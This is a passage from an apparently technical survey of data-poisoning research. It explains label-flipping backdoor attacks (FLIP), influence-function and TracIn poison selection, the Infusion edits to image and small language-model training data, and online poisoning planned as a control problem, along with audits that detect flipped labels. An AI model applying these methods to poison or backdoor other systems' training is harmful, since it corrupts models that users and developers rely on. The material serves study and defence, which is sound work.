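Most of the damage came well below the threshold for reaching the exact target weights. An attacker who only wants to lower accuracy can succeed by moving the victim model's weights part of the way towards the target.

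The attack also depended on poisons with unusual pixel values. In a test on handwritten digits, a linear classifier trained with 10% poison lost 63.8 points of accuracy, but only 26.8 when Lu and colleagues limited the poisons' pixel values to the range found in the clean data. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' explanation for their much weaker result in 2025, when they required every poison to be a valid image.

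### Following a backdoored model's trajectory

In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) used a whole training run as the target. Their attack, FLIP, creates a backdoor by changing only the labels, so the trigger never appears in the training data. A group of dishonest crowd workers hired to label images might be able to do this. The changed labels are visibly wrong, so FLIP is not a clean-label attack.

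#### From an expert to flipped labels

The attacker first backdoors a surrogate model in the ordinary way. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Jha and colleagues put a trigger on copies of all 5,000 truck images, labelled the copies "deer" and added them to the dataset. They trained a network on this data for 20 epochs and saved a checkpoint about four times per epoch. The attacker can't give the resulting model, which they call an *expert*, to the victim, so the attacker needs labels for clean images that make another network train in the same way.

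To find them, the attacker gives every clean image a *soft label*, a set of probabilities such as 80% truck and 20% deer. Each round of crafting picks a random expert checkpoint $\theta_k$ and takes two separate training steps from it. One uses a batch that includes triggered images and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same batch with the triggers removed and the soft labels in place of the original ones, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the soft labels to lower the *trajectory-matching loss*:

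$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2}$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the expert's step changes them by (3, 4), while the step on the soft labels changes them by (3, 3). The squared distance between the two endpoints is 1 and the squared length of the expert's step is 25, so the loss is 1/25 = 0.04. Dividing by the squared length of the expert's step stops the large steps early in training from dominating.

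If the loss were zero at every step, a student that started from the expert's initial weights would follow the expert's entire trajectory. In practice the match is imperfect, and the student drifts away. The attacker differentiates through only one step at a time, and the student's and expert's steps start from the same weights, so the loss in effect compares two gradients. FLIP is therefore close to gradient matching, but it matches the gradients' length as well as their direction, at many checkpoints of a model that is learning the backdoor.

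Crowd workers have to give each image a single class, so the last stage rounds the soft labels. The attacker scores each image by how strongly its soft label favours some wrong class over the correct one, then flips the labels of the highest-scoring images. Most flips relabel trucks as deer, although the method doesn't require this. In a later count of 1,500 flips, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 changed the label to "deer".

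#### How many flips it takes

Jha and colleagues trained new ResNet-32 victim models for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The table shows how often these models classified a truck with the trigger as a deer, for each of three triggers. The last column shows their accuracy on ordinary images in the experiment with the faint wave pattern.

| Flipped labels | Patches in the corners | Faint wave pattern | Three altered pixels | Ordinary accuracy |
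|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.4% |
| 150 | 28.4% | 12.4% | 3.3% | 92.3% |
| 300 | 95.3% | 54.9% | 6.0% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 99.6% | 87.2% | 10.8% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 21.2% | 90.7% |
| 1,500 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 29.9% | 89.9% |

The backdoor's success depends heavily on which images have their labels flipped. When Jha and colleagues flipped 1,000 labels at random within the source class, the backdoor with the wave pattern worked only 16% of the time. Choosing images whose pixels most resembled the trigger raised this to 18%. Both methods needed 5,000 flips to reach about 95%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 83%.

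The attacker can skip the rounding if the victim uses *knowledge distillation*, which trains a student model on the output probabilities of a teacher. An ordinary backdoored teacher did not pass its backdoor on to a student trained on clean images, where it worked only 0.2% of the time. Soft labels crafted by FLIP gave a ResNet-18 student a backdoor that worked 98.7% of the time.

#### More experts and different victims

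Labels crafted with one expert worked nearly as well as those crafted with more. With 500 flips and the wave trigger, they succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 87% for five experts and 90% for fifty. With 1,000 flips, one expert was enough to reach 98%. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that poisons crafted with a single surrogate were ineffective. A single expert supplies about 80 checkpoints, which may provide much of the variety that separate surrogates would. Rounding the labels may also help, because a flipped label can't be tailored to a network's quirks as finely as thousands of pixels can.

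The experts also needed little training. With 1,000 flips, labels crafted on randomly initialized networks succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 85% after one epoch of expert training and 98% after five. Jha and colleagues suggest that shorter expert runs work better because later checkpoints are further from the victim's trajectory. Their results support this only for small attacks. One-epoch experts did best with 250 flips or fewer, but with 500 they succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 90% for five-epoch experts.

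The next table shows how often the wave trigger worked when the expert and the victim had the same or different architectures.

| Expert | Victim | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-32 | 87% | 99% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 | 75% | 93% | 95% |
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | 60% | 87% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 49% | 81% | 82% |
| ResNet-32 | VGG-19 | 23% | 48% | 63% |
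| VGG-19 | VGG-19 | 21% | 48% | 70% |
| ResNet-32 | Pretrained vision transformer | 15% | 31% | 40% |

The victim's architecture affected the attack's success more than whether the expert shared that architecture. ResNet-18 victims were more vulnerable to labels crafted with a ResNet-32 expert than with a ResNet-18 expert, and VGG-19 victims were hard to attack with either expert. The vision transformer was a particularly demanding test because it had been pretrained on other images and only its last layer was fine-tuned.

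Knowing the victim's data mattered more. With 1,000 flips, the attack succeeded 97% of the time if the attacker had 80% of the training images, 63% with 40%, and 16% with 20%. Jha and colleagues take this as evidence that the flips depend more on the data than on any particular trajectory. But the 16% rate, which is no better than random flipping, may have a simpler explanation. A fifth of CIFAR-10 contains only about 1,000 trucks, so the attacker has few good candidates to choose from.

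### Finding the flipped labels

Jha and colleagues tested three defences. Two mostly failed against the wave and patch triggers. The third, SPECTRE, looks for statistical outliers in the victim model's internal representations of the training images, and it reduced the wave trigger's success with 1,500 flips to 1.7%. Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced the attack and this defence in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, then studied what makes such an audit work.

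One of their audits compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours, the images that a network represents most similarly. They tested it with representations from different networks and measured the probability that it rates a flipped label as more suspicious than a correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In an attack that makes the victim mistake dogs with the trigger for cats, the audit scored 0.546 with the poisoned victim's representations and 0.967 with those of DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels.

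The poisoned victim model is poorly suited to auditing its training labels because it was trained to fit them. To confirm this, Dey and Islam trained the same architecture on clean labels, and the score rose to 0.995. A real defender would already need the clean labels to do this, but the test shows that the poisoned labels caused the problem, not the architecture or ordinary supervised training.

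Their most effective audit against the standard attack compares each image with the average DINOv2 representation of every class and flags those that fit another class better. They deleted the flagged images, retrained the victim model and measured how much of the backdoor remained. All the attacks in the table used 1,500 flips.

| Attack | Audit | Images deleted | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor success |
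|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Dogs and cats are harder partly because some dog images are already close to cat images in DINOv2's features. For 265 dog images, at least half of the nearest neighbours were cats, so the label "cat" would not stand out. No truck image had that large a share of deer among its nearest neighbours. A clean model also classifies 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, so the backdoor does not account for all of the remaining 24.3%.

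#### Why ranking scores can mislead

The "retraining" in the paper's title is a way to judge audits, not to find bad labels. Researchers usually compare audits by how well they rank flipped labels above correct ones, but Dey and Islam found that a better ranking score doesn't always lead to a safer model. On the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored slightly better than the class-average audit, 0.959 against 0.951. After each audit deleted 2,728 images and the victim retrained, the backdoor worked 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with class averages.

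The ranking score covers all 50,000 images, while the defender deletes only the most suspicious 5% or so. An audit can therefore rank most flipped labels above most correct ones and still put too few of them near the top. Retraining measures the effect of deleting the images the defender selects. Dey and Islam also report cases where a better measure of the top of the list failed to predict the safer model, but those differences were only about three percentage points, similar to the variation between training runs.

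An attacker who knows about the audit can avoid flips it would catch. Against such an attacker, the class-average audit found 1.4% of the flips in the dog-to-cat attack, while the nearest-neighbour audit found 58.5%. Avoiding detection also weakened the attack, which succeeded less than 30% of the time even when the defender deleted nothing. Dey and Islam's attacker only chose among existing flips, so a more capable attacker who crafted new labels with the audit in mind might do better.

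The experiments used only ResNet-32 victim models on CIFAR-10, and the conclusions are based on the wave trigger. DINOv2 represents CIFAR-10's classes unusually well, so the audit may be less useful for medical scans or satellite photos, which look different from the web images DINOv2 was trained on.

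## Estimating effects with influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, which an attacker can use to choose which examples to alter. It needs only a single trained checkpoint and doesn't require retraining the model for each example. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s to see how much a fitted model depended on individual data points, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

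### The formula

Suppose a model has finished training with weights $\hat\theta$. Someone now counts one training example $z$ slightly more heavily in the loss, by an amount $\epsilon$, and trains the model again. The influence of $z$ is the rate at which the adversarial loss changes as $\epsilon$ rises from zero:

$$I(z) = -\, g_{\text{adv}}^\top \, H^{-1} \, g_z$$

The last factor, $g_z$, is the gradient of the training loss on the example at $\hat\theta$. The example pulls the weights against this gradient, hence the minus sign.

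$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction around $\hat\theta$. Its inverse converts the example's gradient into a change in the weights. The weights move until the gradient from the rest of the training data cancels the example's gradient, so they move far in directions where the loss curves little and barely move where it curves sharply.

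The first factor, $g_{\text{adv}}$, is the gradient of the adversarial loss. It converts a change in the weights into a change in the behaviour the attacker cares about. A negative score means counting $z$ more heavily would lower the adversarial loss. Adding a new poison to $n$ examples is like raising its weight from 0 to $1/n$, so the predicted change in the adversarial loss is $I(z)/n$.

In the one-weight model trained on nine numbers that average 0, a poison of 10 has a gradient of −20 at the trained weight, and the Hessian is 2. The estimated change in the weight is therefore $10\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1/9$, the estimate is 1.11, but the weight actually moves by 1. The estimate is too high because it extrapolates linearly from a tiny change, and adding one number to nine is too large a change for that to be accurate.

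When a model has more than one weight, curvature can reverse the sign of the predicted effect. Suppose a model has two weights, its loss has a curvature of 10 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and the gradients are $g_{\text{adv}} = (2, -1)$ and $g_z = (1, 1)$. Their dot product is 1, so one small training step on $z$ lowers the adversarial loss, because the first weight's contribution outweighs the second's. Over a full run, however, the first weight soon stops moving because its curvature is high, while the second continues. The first moves by only $-0.1\epsilon$ in total and the second by $-2\epsilon$, which raises the adversarial loss by $1.8\epsilon$.

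When Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of the influence estimate for a linear classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7. Many of those training images actually made the test image harder to recognize.

A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to store or invert in practice. Koh and Liang approximated $H^{-1} g_{\text{adv}}$ by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and each product takes about as long as computing a gradient. The attacker computes $H^{-1} g_{\text{adv}}$ once and can then use it to score every training example.

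### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the trained weights exactly minimize the training loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so there is only one minimum. Deep networks violate both assumptions. Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, and the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, so the Hessian may have no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) names the non-invertible Hessian and the huge number of weights as the main obstacles. The usual fix for the missing inverse is *damping*, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction so that an inverse exists.

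Koh and Liang tested the damped version on a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, which had not converged after 500,000 training steps. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual effects of deletion had a correlation of 0.86. But after each deletion they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again from random ones.

Later tests went less well. According to Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, work by Basu and colleagues in 2020 found that influence functions often failed to predict the effect of retraining deep networks and called the estimates fragile. Bae and colleagues then split the error into five parts. Two of them, the straight-line forecast and the imprecise inverse, are errors in the calculation, and they were usually at least ten times smaller than the rest.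 The other three come from comparing the forecast with the wrong event:

- A network retrained from random weights can reach a different minimum from one that continues from its trained weights.
- Damping amounts to a penalty on moving away from the current weights.
- If the network had not converged, retraining also shows the effect of training for longer.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead estimate, fairly accurately, how the model would change if it adjusted to the altered data while staying close to its current predictions. They compare the effect of damping to that of training for only a limited number of further steps from the checkpoint.

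Influence functions may still be useful for crafting poisons, depending on how the victim trains. The formula roughly describes fine-tuning a public model for a short time. It doesn't describe training from new random weights, so it gives the attacker much less reason to expect the poisons to work in that case.

### Editing one training image

To use the formula for an attack, Koh and Liang treated an edit as removing the original example and adding the altered one. If the edit $\delta$ is small, the adversarial loss changes by about

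$$\Delta L_{\text{adv}} \approx -\frac{1}{n}\; g_{\text{adv}}^\top \, H^{-1} \, M \, \delta$$

where $M$ records how the example's training gradient changes as each pixel changes. The attacker picks the $\delta$ that makes the right-hand side as negative as possible.

One test of this attack used a large pretrained network with only its top layer trainable, which was trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish. The attacker altered one training image, retrained the top layer, recomputed the influence, and repeated this up to 100 times. Altering one training image was enough to flip the predicted label for 57% of the 591 test images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Altering two was enough to flip 77%, and altering ten was enough to flip all but one. The pixel changes were so small that saving the images in the usual 8-bit format would have rounded them away.

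These conditions suited the method unusually well. Training a single top layer is a convex problem, so retraining gives nearly the same parameters every time, and the attacker had a new checkpoint after every edit. Ambiguous images were also especially effective poisons. One effective example showed both a dog and a fish, and the classifier was less confident in its label than in the label of any other training image.

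### Adding up checkpoints with TracIn

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run instead of analyzing only the final model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ideal score for each training example, which is the total reduction in loss on a chosen test case over all the training steps that use the example. The scores of all the training examples sum to the total fall in the test loss during the run.

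Computing this exactly would mean replaying every step, so they made two approximations. The dot product of the two gradients, multiplied by the learning rate, stands in for the change in loss, and saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ stand in for the full trajectory. With the adversarial loss as the test loss, the score is

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \; g_z(\theta_i) \cdot g_{\text{adv}}(\theta_i)$$

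A positive score means that the example lowers the adversarial loss, which is the opposite of the sign convention for influence functions.

Suppose an attacker has two checkpoints. At the first, the learning rate is 0.1 and the dot product is 2, for a contribution of 0.2. At the second, the learning rate has fallen to 0.05 and the dot product is −1, for a contribution of −0.05. The total is 0.15, so the example helped the attacker over the whole run. An attacker who used only the last checkpoint would get −0.05, which has the wrong sign, and would discard a useful example.

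*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that many users of TracIn compute it only at the last checkpoint to save computation. Garima and colleagues had warned that this can give noisy scores, because the gradients become tiny once training has converged. On a small network for handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step score more closely than the last checkpoint did.

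Different checkpoints also help find different examples. Garima and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of CIFAR-10 and used TracIn to find the wrong labels. They found relatively more mislabelled deer and frogs with the checkpoint from epoch 30 and relatively more trucks with the one from epoch 150, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. A TracIn ranking based on several checkpoints put more than 80% of the mislabelled images in its top fifth. A ranking by influence functions put fewer than half there, though both methods used only the network's last layer.

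#### What the sum leaves out

In Garima and colleagues' test on digits, the dot products had a correlation of 0.978 with the real change in loss at each step. Using only checkpoints is a rougher approximation, which assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant over that interval. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the scores less accurate.

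The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the step-by-step version almost certainly gives two identical examples different scores because training uses them at different moments. The checkpoint version gives them the same score, and this loss of detail can help a poisoner who can't know the victim's batch order and so has no use for differences that depend on it.

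TracIn's more serious gap is that it measures an example's effect when the model trains on it and ignores how later steps change that effect. If training on clean data moves the weights back over the next hundred steps, the score doesn't fall. Influence functions, like unrolling, try to measure the effect that remains at the end of training.

Garima and colleagues say that TracIn can also score an example that was never in the training data, by estimating the effect it would have had at each checkpoint. Poisoners need this estimate, but the checkpoints come from a run without the poison, so they may differ from those of a poisoned run. Souri and colleagues retrained their surrogate models while crafting the poison because of a similar worry.

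Gradient matching is close to running TracIn in reverse at a single checkpoint. TracIn scores fixed examples by the dot product of gradients, while the attacker alters the examples to increase that dot product after dividing it by the gradients' lengths. The same division is useful for scoring. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* explains that outliers with very large gradients otherwise look more influential than they are.

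It is unclear whether computing the Hessian is worthwhile for large models. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) traced unintended model behaviours back to training data. They found that simple approximations without curvature matched or beat standard influence functions and ran over 20 times faster. They did not craft poisons, and doing so may depend more on accurate curvature.

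### Infusion

In 2026, Rosser and colleagues extended Koh and Liang's attack to many edits at once and to larger networks. Infusion adds no new documents to the training set (they use "document" for an image as well as a text). It makes small changes to existing ones:

1. Train a model and choose a *measurement*, any differentiable number that reflects the target behaviour, such as the probability of calling one particular photo a ship.
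2. Compute the measurement's gradient at the trained checkpoint and multiply it by an approximate inverse Hessian.
3. Use the result to score every training document, and select the 100 with the most negative influence.
4. Alter those documents step by step in the direction that the editing formula recommends, pulling back any change that exceeds the limit.
5. Load an earlier checkpoint from the same run and finish training on the altered data.

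The second step uses an approximation called EK-FAC. It ignores how weights in different layers interact and summarizes each layer's curvature with two much smaller tables, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then corrects the estimated curvature along the main directions. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full block of the Hessian would have about 69 billion entries, while the two tables have about 524,000 in total. This approximation makes the estimates less accurate. *Delta-Influence*, a method for tracing poisons after an attack, reports that EK-FAC often fails to connect a model's abnormal behaviour to the poisons that caused it.

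Rosser and colleagues compared five ways of choosing training examples on CIFAR-10. Choosing those with the most negative scores worked clearly better than choosing those with the most positive scores, those with the largest absolute scores, the last 100 in training order, or 100 at random. They describe the chosen examples as those whose removal would most help the target behaviour, which would mean that the attack rewrites examples that work against that behaviour. But they treat the measurement as a loss in one place and as something to increase in another, so this reading of the sign is uncertain.

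The forecast also adds up the effects of the 100 edits as though each happened alone. Muhamed and colleagues' backdoor experiments on language models showed that a sum like this can differ greatly from the actual combined effect.

#### Results on CIFAR-10

In the image experiments, the attacker altered 100 of the 45,000 training images, or 0.2%. The victim model was the attacker's own classifier, retrained only for the last of its ten epochs.

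Across 2,000 combinations of a test image and a target class, the probability of the target class rose every time, by 23 percentage points on average. The standard deviation was 28 points, so some gains were large and many were very small. The classifier chose the target class in 10% of cases before the attack and 37.4% after it, so the attack changed 547 of the roughly 1,800 predictions it could have changed, or about 30%.

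Random noise of the same kind had almost no effect, which confirms that the direction of the edits matters. Adding a few copies of the test image with the wrong label raised the target's probability more than Infusion did. According to an abstract on the ICLR website, Infusion can be competitive with "inserting the explicit poison samples", but the later preprint version limits the comparison to a small number of explicit examples. Infusion's advantage is concealment, since none of its edited images shows the target image with a false label.

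#### Longer retraining and other architectures

Rosser and colleagues also restarted training from earlier checkpoints, as far back as epoch 0, which meant retraining from scratch for ten epochs. The attack generally weakened the longer the victim trained on the altered data. A victim that trains for ten epochs sees each edited image ten times instead of once, so the attack should have grown stronger if the edits were effective at every stage.

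Rosser and colleagues suggest that the model has more time to recover and that errors in the straight-line forecast accumulate. Bae and colleagues' analysis points to the same result for a different reason, because a damped influence function describes a short continuation from the current checkpoint, not training from scratch. Gradient matching ignores curvature, yet Geiping and colleagues' poisons usually worked on victim models trained from scratch. However, they altered about five times as large a share of the data as Rosser and colleagues did, so the two results are hard to compare.

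The transfer results are weaker than the abstract implies, and Rosser and colleagues themselves call the transfer inconsistent. They crafted edits on a ResNet and used them against a plain convolutional network, then did the reverse. Some edits raised the target's probability on the other architecture, but the published charts show the best shifts, not the average ones.

#### Ciphers and stories

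Infusion rarely changed a prediction outside image classification. In one experiment, Rosser and colleagues trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) on Caesar ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They edited 100 of 30,000 training examples to try to make a model use the wrong shift. In one attack, using a 29-letter alphabet, they tried to make the model shift letters by 9 places when asked for 16. The edits made 9 more likely relative to the other wrong answers, but the model still predicted 16 with high confidence.

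With a 26-letter alphabet, the attack worked better when the requested and target shifts differed by an even number, which shares a factor with 26. With 29 letters, no difference shares a factor with the alphabet size because 29 is prime, and the scores were lower throughout. Transformers trained on this kind of arithmetic often represent numbers as positions on circles, and Rosser and colleagues think the edits exploit this representation. They conclude that Infusion is best at strengthening patterns the model has already learned.

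Their largest test used a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on 2.1 million short children's stories for about nine epochs. They tried to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" for "bee". They edited 100 of the last 64,000 training stories and reran the final 1,000 training steps.

Much like Bouaziz and colleagues, the attacker adjusted a mixture of tokens at each position in a story, then kept the most probable token after 30 rounds. This changed about 19 tokens per story, or a tenth of the text. In one story edited for the "cat" and "bee" attack, the procedure removed the word "cat" and inserted words such as "bee" and "hive", which seems at first to work against the attacker.

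Over 90 pairs of different animals, the edits usually raised the target animal's probability, and raised it by more than that of the eight animals outside the pair. But the target became more likely than the correct animal at only about 0.1% of positions. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to the larger model, the much larger training set, the rougher estimate of curvature and the difficulty of optimizing over whole tokens. They say there is no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

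Influence estimates can fail in language models even when nobody edits the text. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by how much they should encourage a model to decline questions that have no reliable answer. At each end of the ranking, Luo, Wang and colleagues tried deleting the examples and, separately, doubling their weight, changing 2.5% of the data each time. They retrained four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters from the same starting weights and with the same data order, so random differences between runs could not hide the effect.

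The models' behaviour still did not reliably move in the predicted direction, and sometimes it moved the opposite way. Making the weight changes larger or smaller did not fix this. However, rewriting the answers in the examples selected by the ranking changed behaviour much more than rewriting those in random examples. The ranking was therefore more useful for finding examples where an intervention would matter than for predicting the effect of reweighting them.

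## Updating poisons while the victim trains

In every method so far, the attacker fixes the poisons before the victim trains on them, so the forecast has to hold for the whole run. An attacker who can see the victim's current weights has an easier problem, because they can forecast a single step, supply a poison for it, and check the new weights before choosing the next poison.

Take the earlier model that trains on one clean point and one poison $p$. Each step gives

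$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,\theta + 0.1\,(1 + p)$$

The weight is now 1, and the attacker wants it to be 2. Setting the right-hand side to 2 gives $p = 11$, so one poison moves the weight to 2 in one step. After that, $p = 3$ keeps it there.

Suppose another attacker has only an old checkpoint, saved when the weight was 0. Solving the same equation with that weight gives $p = 19$. But the victim's weight is now 1, so the step takes it to 2.8. If this attacker then switches to $p = 3$, the weight moves back towards 2, because each step shrinks the error by a fifth. This recovery isn't guaranteed in deep networks, because small differences between two sets of weights can grow as training continues.

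Seeing the weights doesn't help the attacker if the limit on the poisons is too tight. If $p$ can't exceed 2, the attacker's best choice at every step is 2, which moves the weight to 1.1, then 1.18, and so on towards 1.5. No sequence of poisons can move the weight past 1.5, because at 1.5 the clean point's pull cancels the poison's strongest pull.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, used it to describe an attacker who intercepts a stream of training examples and can alter each one before the victim learns from it. Their formulation has four parts:

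- The state is the victim's current weights and the clean example that is about to arrive.
- The action is the poison that the attacker puts in place of that example.
- The transition is one training step on the poison, after which the next clean example arrives at random.
- The cost of a step is the adversarial loss plus a charge for how much the poison differs from the clean example.

If $z_t$ is the clean example at step $t$, $p_t$ the poison and $c$ the charge, the attacker wants to minimize

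$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\, \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_t) + c(z_t, p_t) \,\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, p_t)$$

Here $f$ is the victim's training step, $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker's goal matters relative to the size of the changes, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 so that later steps count for less. The solution is a *policy*, a rule that gives a poison for any combination of model weights and incoming example.

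The simplest policy is greedy, minimizing only the attacker's loss at the next step. To see the drawback, suppose the clean value of $p$ in the one-weight model is 1 and the attacker's loss at each step is $10(\theta - 2)^2 + (p - 1)^2$. The table shows the long-run result for each attacker.

| Attacker | Poison | Weight | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Greedy | 1.67 | 1.33 | 4.89 |
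| Best possible | 2.43 | 1.71 | 2.86 |

Raising $p$ by one unit adds 0.1 to the weight at the next step, of which 0.08 remains one step later, 0.064 the step after that, and so on. Summed over all steps, the effect is 0.5, five times the immediate effect. The greedy attacker weighs the full penalty for a larger poison against only a fifth of its benefit, so it changes the data too little.

### Planning without knowing the future

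A real attacker doesn't know which examples will arrive later. Zhang and colleagues' first solution is what engineers call model predictive control. At each step, the attacker simulates future examples by sampling from those seen so far, plans a poison for each of the next $h$ steps, and uses only the first poison. After the victim's update, the attacker plans again from the new weights.

The second solution is reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error on simulated streams. The network trains once, before the attack, and then produces each poison directly. The method doesn't need a formula for the victim's training step.

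Zhang and colleagues tested both on a small clustering problem. The victim learns the centres of two groups of numbers, whose true centres are −1 and 1. Its estimates start at −2 and 2, and the attacker wants to push them outwards to −3 and 3. The table gives the total discounted cost over 500 steps. The last row is for a clairvoyant attacker, who knows the entire stream in advance.

| Attacker | Total cost |
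|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

Knowing the future improved the attack by less than 1% here. The planner made large changes at first to move the centres quickly, then needed only small ones to hold them in place. The greedy attacker never made the large early changes and failed to push the centres outwards.

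Zhang and colleagues ran ten experiments on real datasets, attacking logistic regression in five and clustering in five. In the seven experiments where they could plan 80 steps ahead, planning matched the clairvoyant attacker. In the other three, they could plan only 20 steps ahead, and reinforcement learning did better than planning. They allowed the planner up to 24 hours for 300 poisons, or almost five minutes each, so it would be too slow for a fast data stream even with these small models.

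They also proved that not knowing the data's distribution weakens the attack by at most an amount proportional to the error in the attacker's estimate of it. If the stream draws at random from a finite dataset, this bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ examples.

### When greedy attacks work

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, reached a different verdict on greedy attacks and found that they can come close to clairvoyant ones. They studied a "student" model that learns from a stream of examples labelled by a "teacher". The attacker has a target model in mind and changes only the labels, replacing each with a mixture of the teacher's answer $y$ and the target's answer $y^*$:

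$$y^{\dagger} = (1 - a)\, y + a\, y^*$$

The attacker chooses $a$ for each batch, where 0 means no change and 1 means the target's answer.

Their greedy attacker also looks only one step ahead, but multiplies the benefit at that step by a factor that accounts for all the later benefits. In their linear model, this factor should in theory equal the number of steps that a change to the student lasts, which was 50 in their experiments. The same correction works in the one-weight example, where a greedy attacker who multiplies the benefit by 5 settles at exactly the best poison, 2.43.

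This probably explains most of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker used no such multiplier, although their learning rate of 0.01 made changes last a hundred steps or more. Margiotta and colleagues also compared costs after the student had stabilized, while Zhang and colleagues included the early steps, when costs were high.

#### A sudden collapse

For a linear student trained on very large batches, Margiotta and colleagues solved the control problem exactly. Let $C$ be the price of changing labels. Under the best attack, the student's weights settle a fraction $d$ of the way from the teacher's to the target's, with

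$$d = \frac{1}{1 + C}$$

If the target is the teacher's opposite, with weights $-w$ instead of $w$, the student settles at $(1 - 2d)\,w$. As long as $d$ is below one half, the student is a scaled-down copy of the teacher and classifies everything correctly. Every answer flips once $d$ passes one half, so accuracy falls from 100% to zero as soon as $C$ drops below 1, even though the weights change smoothly.

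The greedy attack was more effective with smaller batches. For batches of $P$ examples, the average distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{P}{P+2}\, C}$$

With $C = 1$, this is 0.5 for very large batches, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.75 for single examples. The attacker must use one value of $a$ for the whole batch, so smaller batches allow finer control. An attacker who picks a separate $a$ for each label gets 0.75 at any batch size.

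These formulas assume the attacker can change every label. If the attacker can change only a tenth of the labels in a large batch, the penalty for changing them must be a tenth as large for the attack to cause the same collapse.

Accuracy also fell sharply in experiments on images. Margiotta and colleagues attacked two small models learning to distinguish 1s from 7s, and two larger pretrained networks in which only the last layer was learning to distinguish cats from dogs. They ran one of the small models, a convolutional network, only once per setting because calibrating the greedy attack took so long.

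### Which examples to change

An attacker who can change only a few examples also has to decide when to act. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this choice for linear classifiers in two settings, assuming a clairvoyant attacker. In the *semi-online* setting, the victim uses only the final classifier, so the attacker tries to damage that one. In the *fully online* setting, the victim uses the classifier while it is still learning, so the attacker tries to cause errors throughout training.

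They compared three attacks:

- The incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example currently has the largest effect on the goal.
- The interval attack finds the best block of consecutive examples to alter.
- The teach-and-reinforce attack alters some examples at the start to mislead the classifier, then others at regular intervals to keep it misled.

The attacker computes an example's effect by unrolling all the training steps that follow it. In the one-weight model, raising the last poison by one unit adds 0.1 to the final weight, but raising a poison used ten steps earlier by the same amount adds only 0.01. This suggests saving the poisons for the end of training if only the final weight matters.

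The opposite of that advice can apply when the learning rate falls during training, because late examples then barely change the weights. Wang and Chaudhuri tried three learning rate schedules on streams of 400 examples from four datasets. The table shows where the incremental and interval attacks made most of their changes.

| Learning rate | Final classifier matters | Every classifier matters |
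|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start, or spread out |
| Falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ | End | Start, or spread out |
| Falls as $1/t$ | Start | Start |

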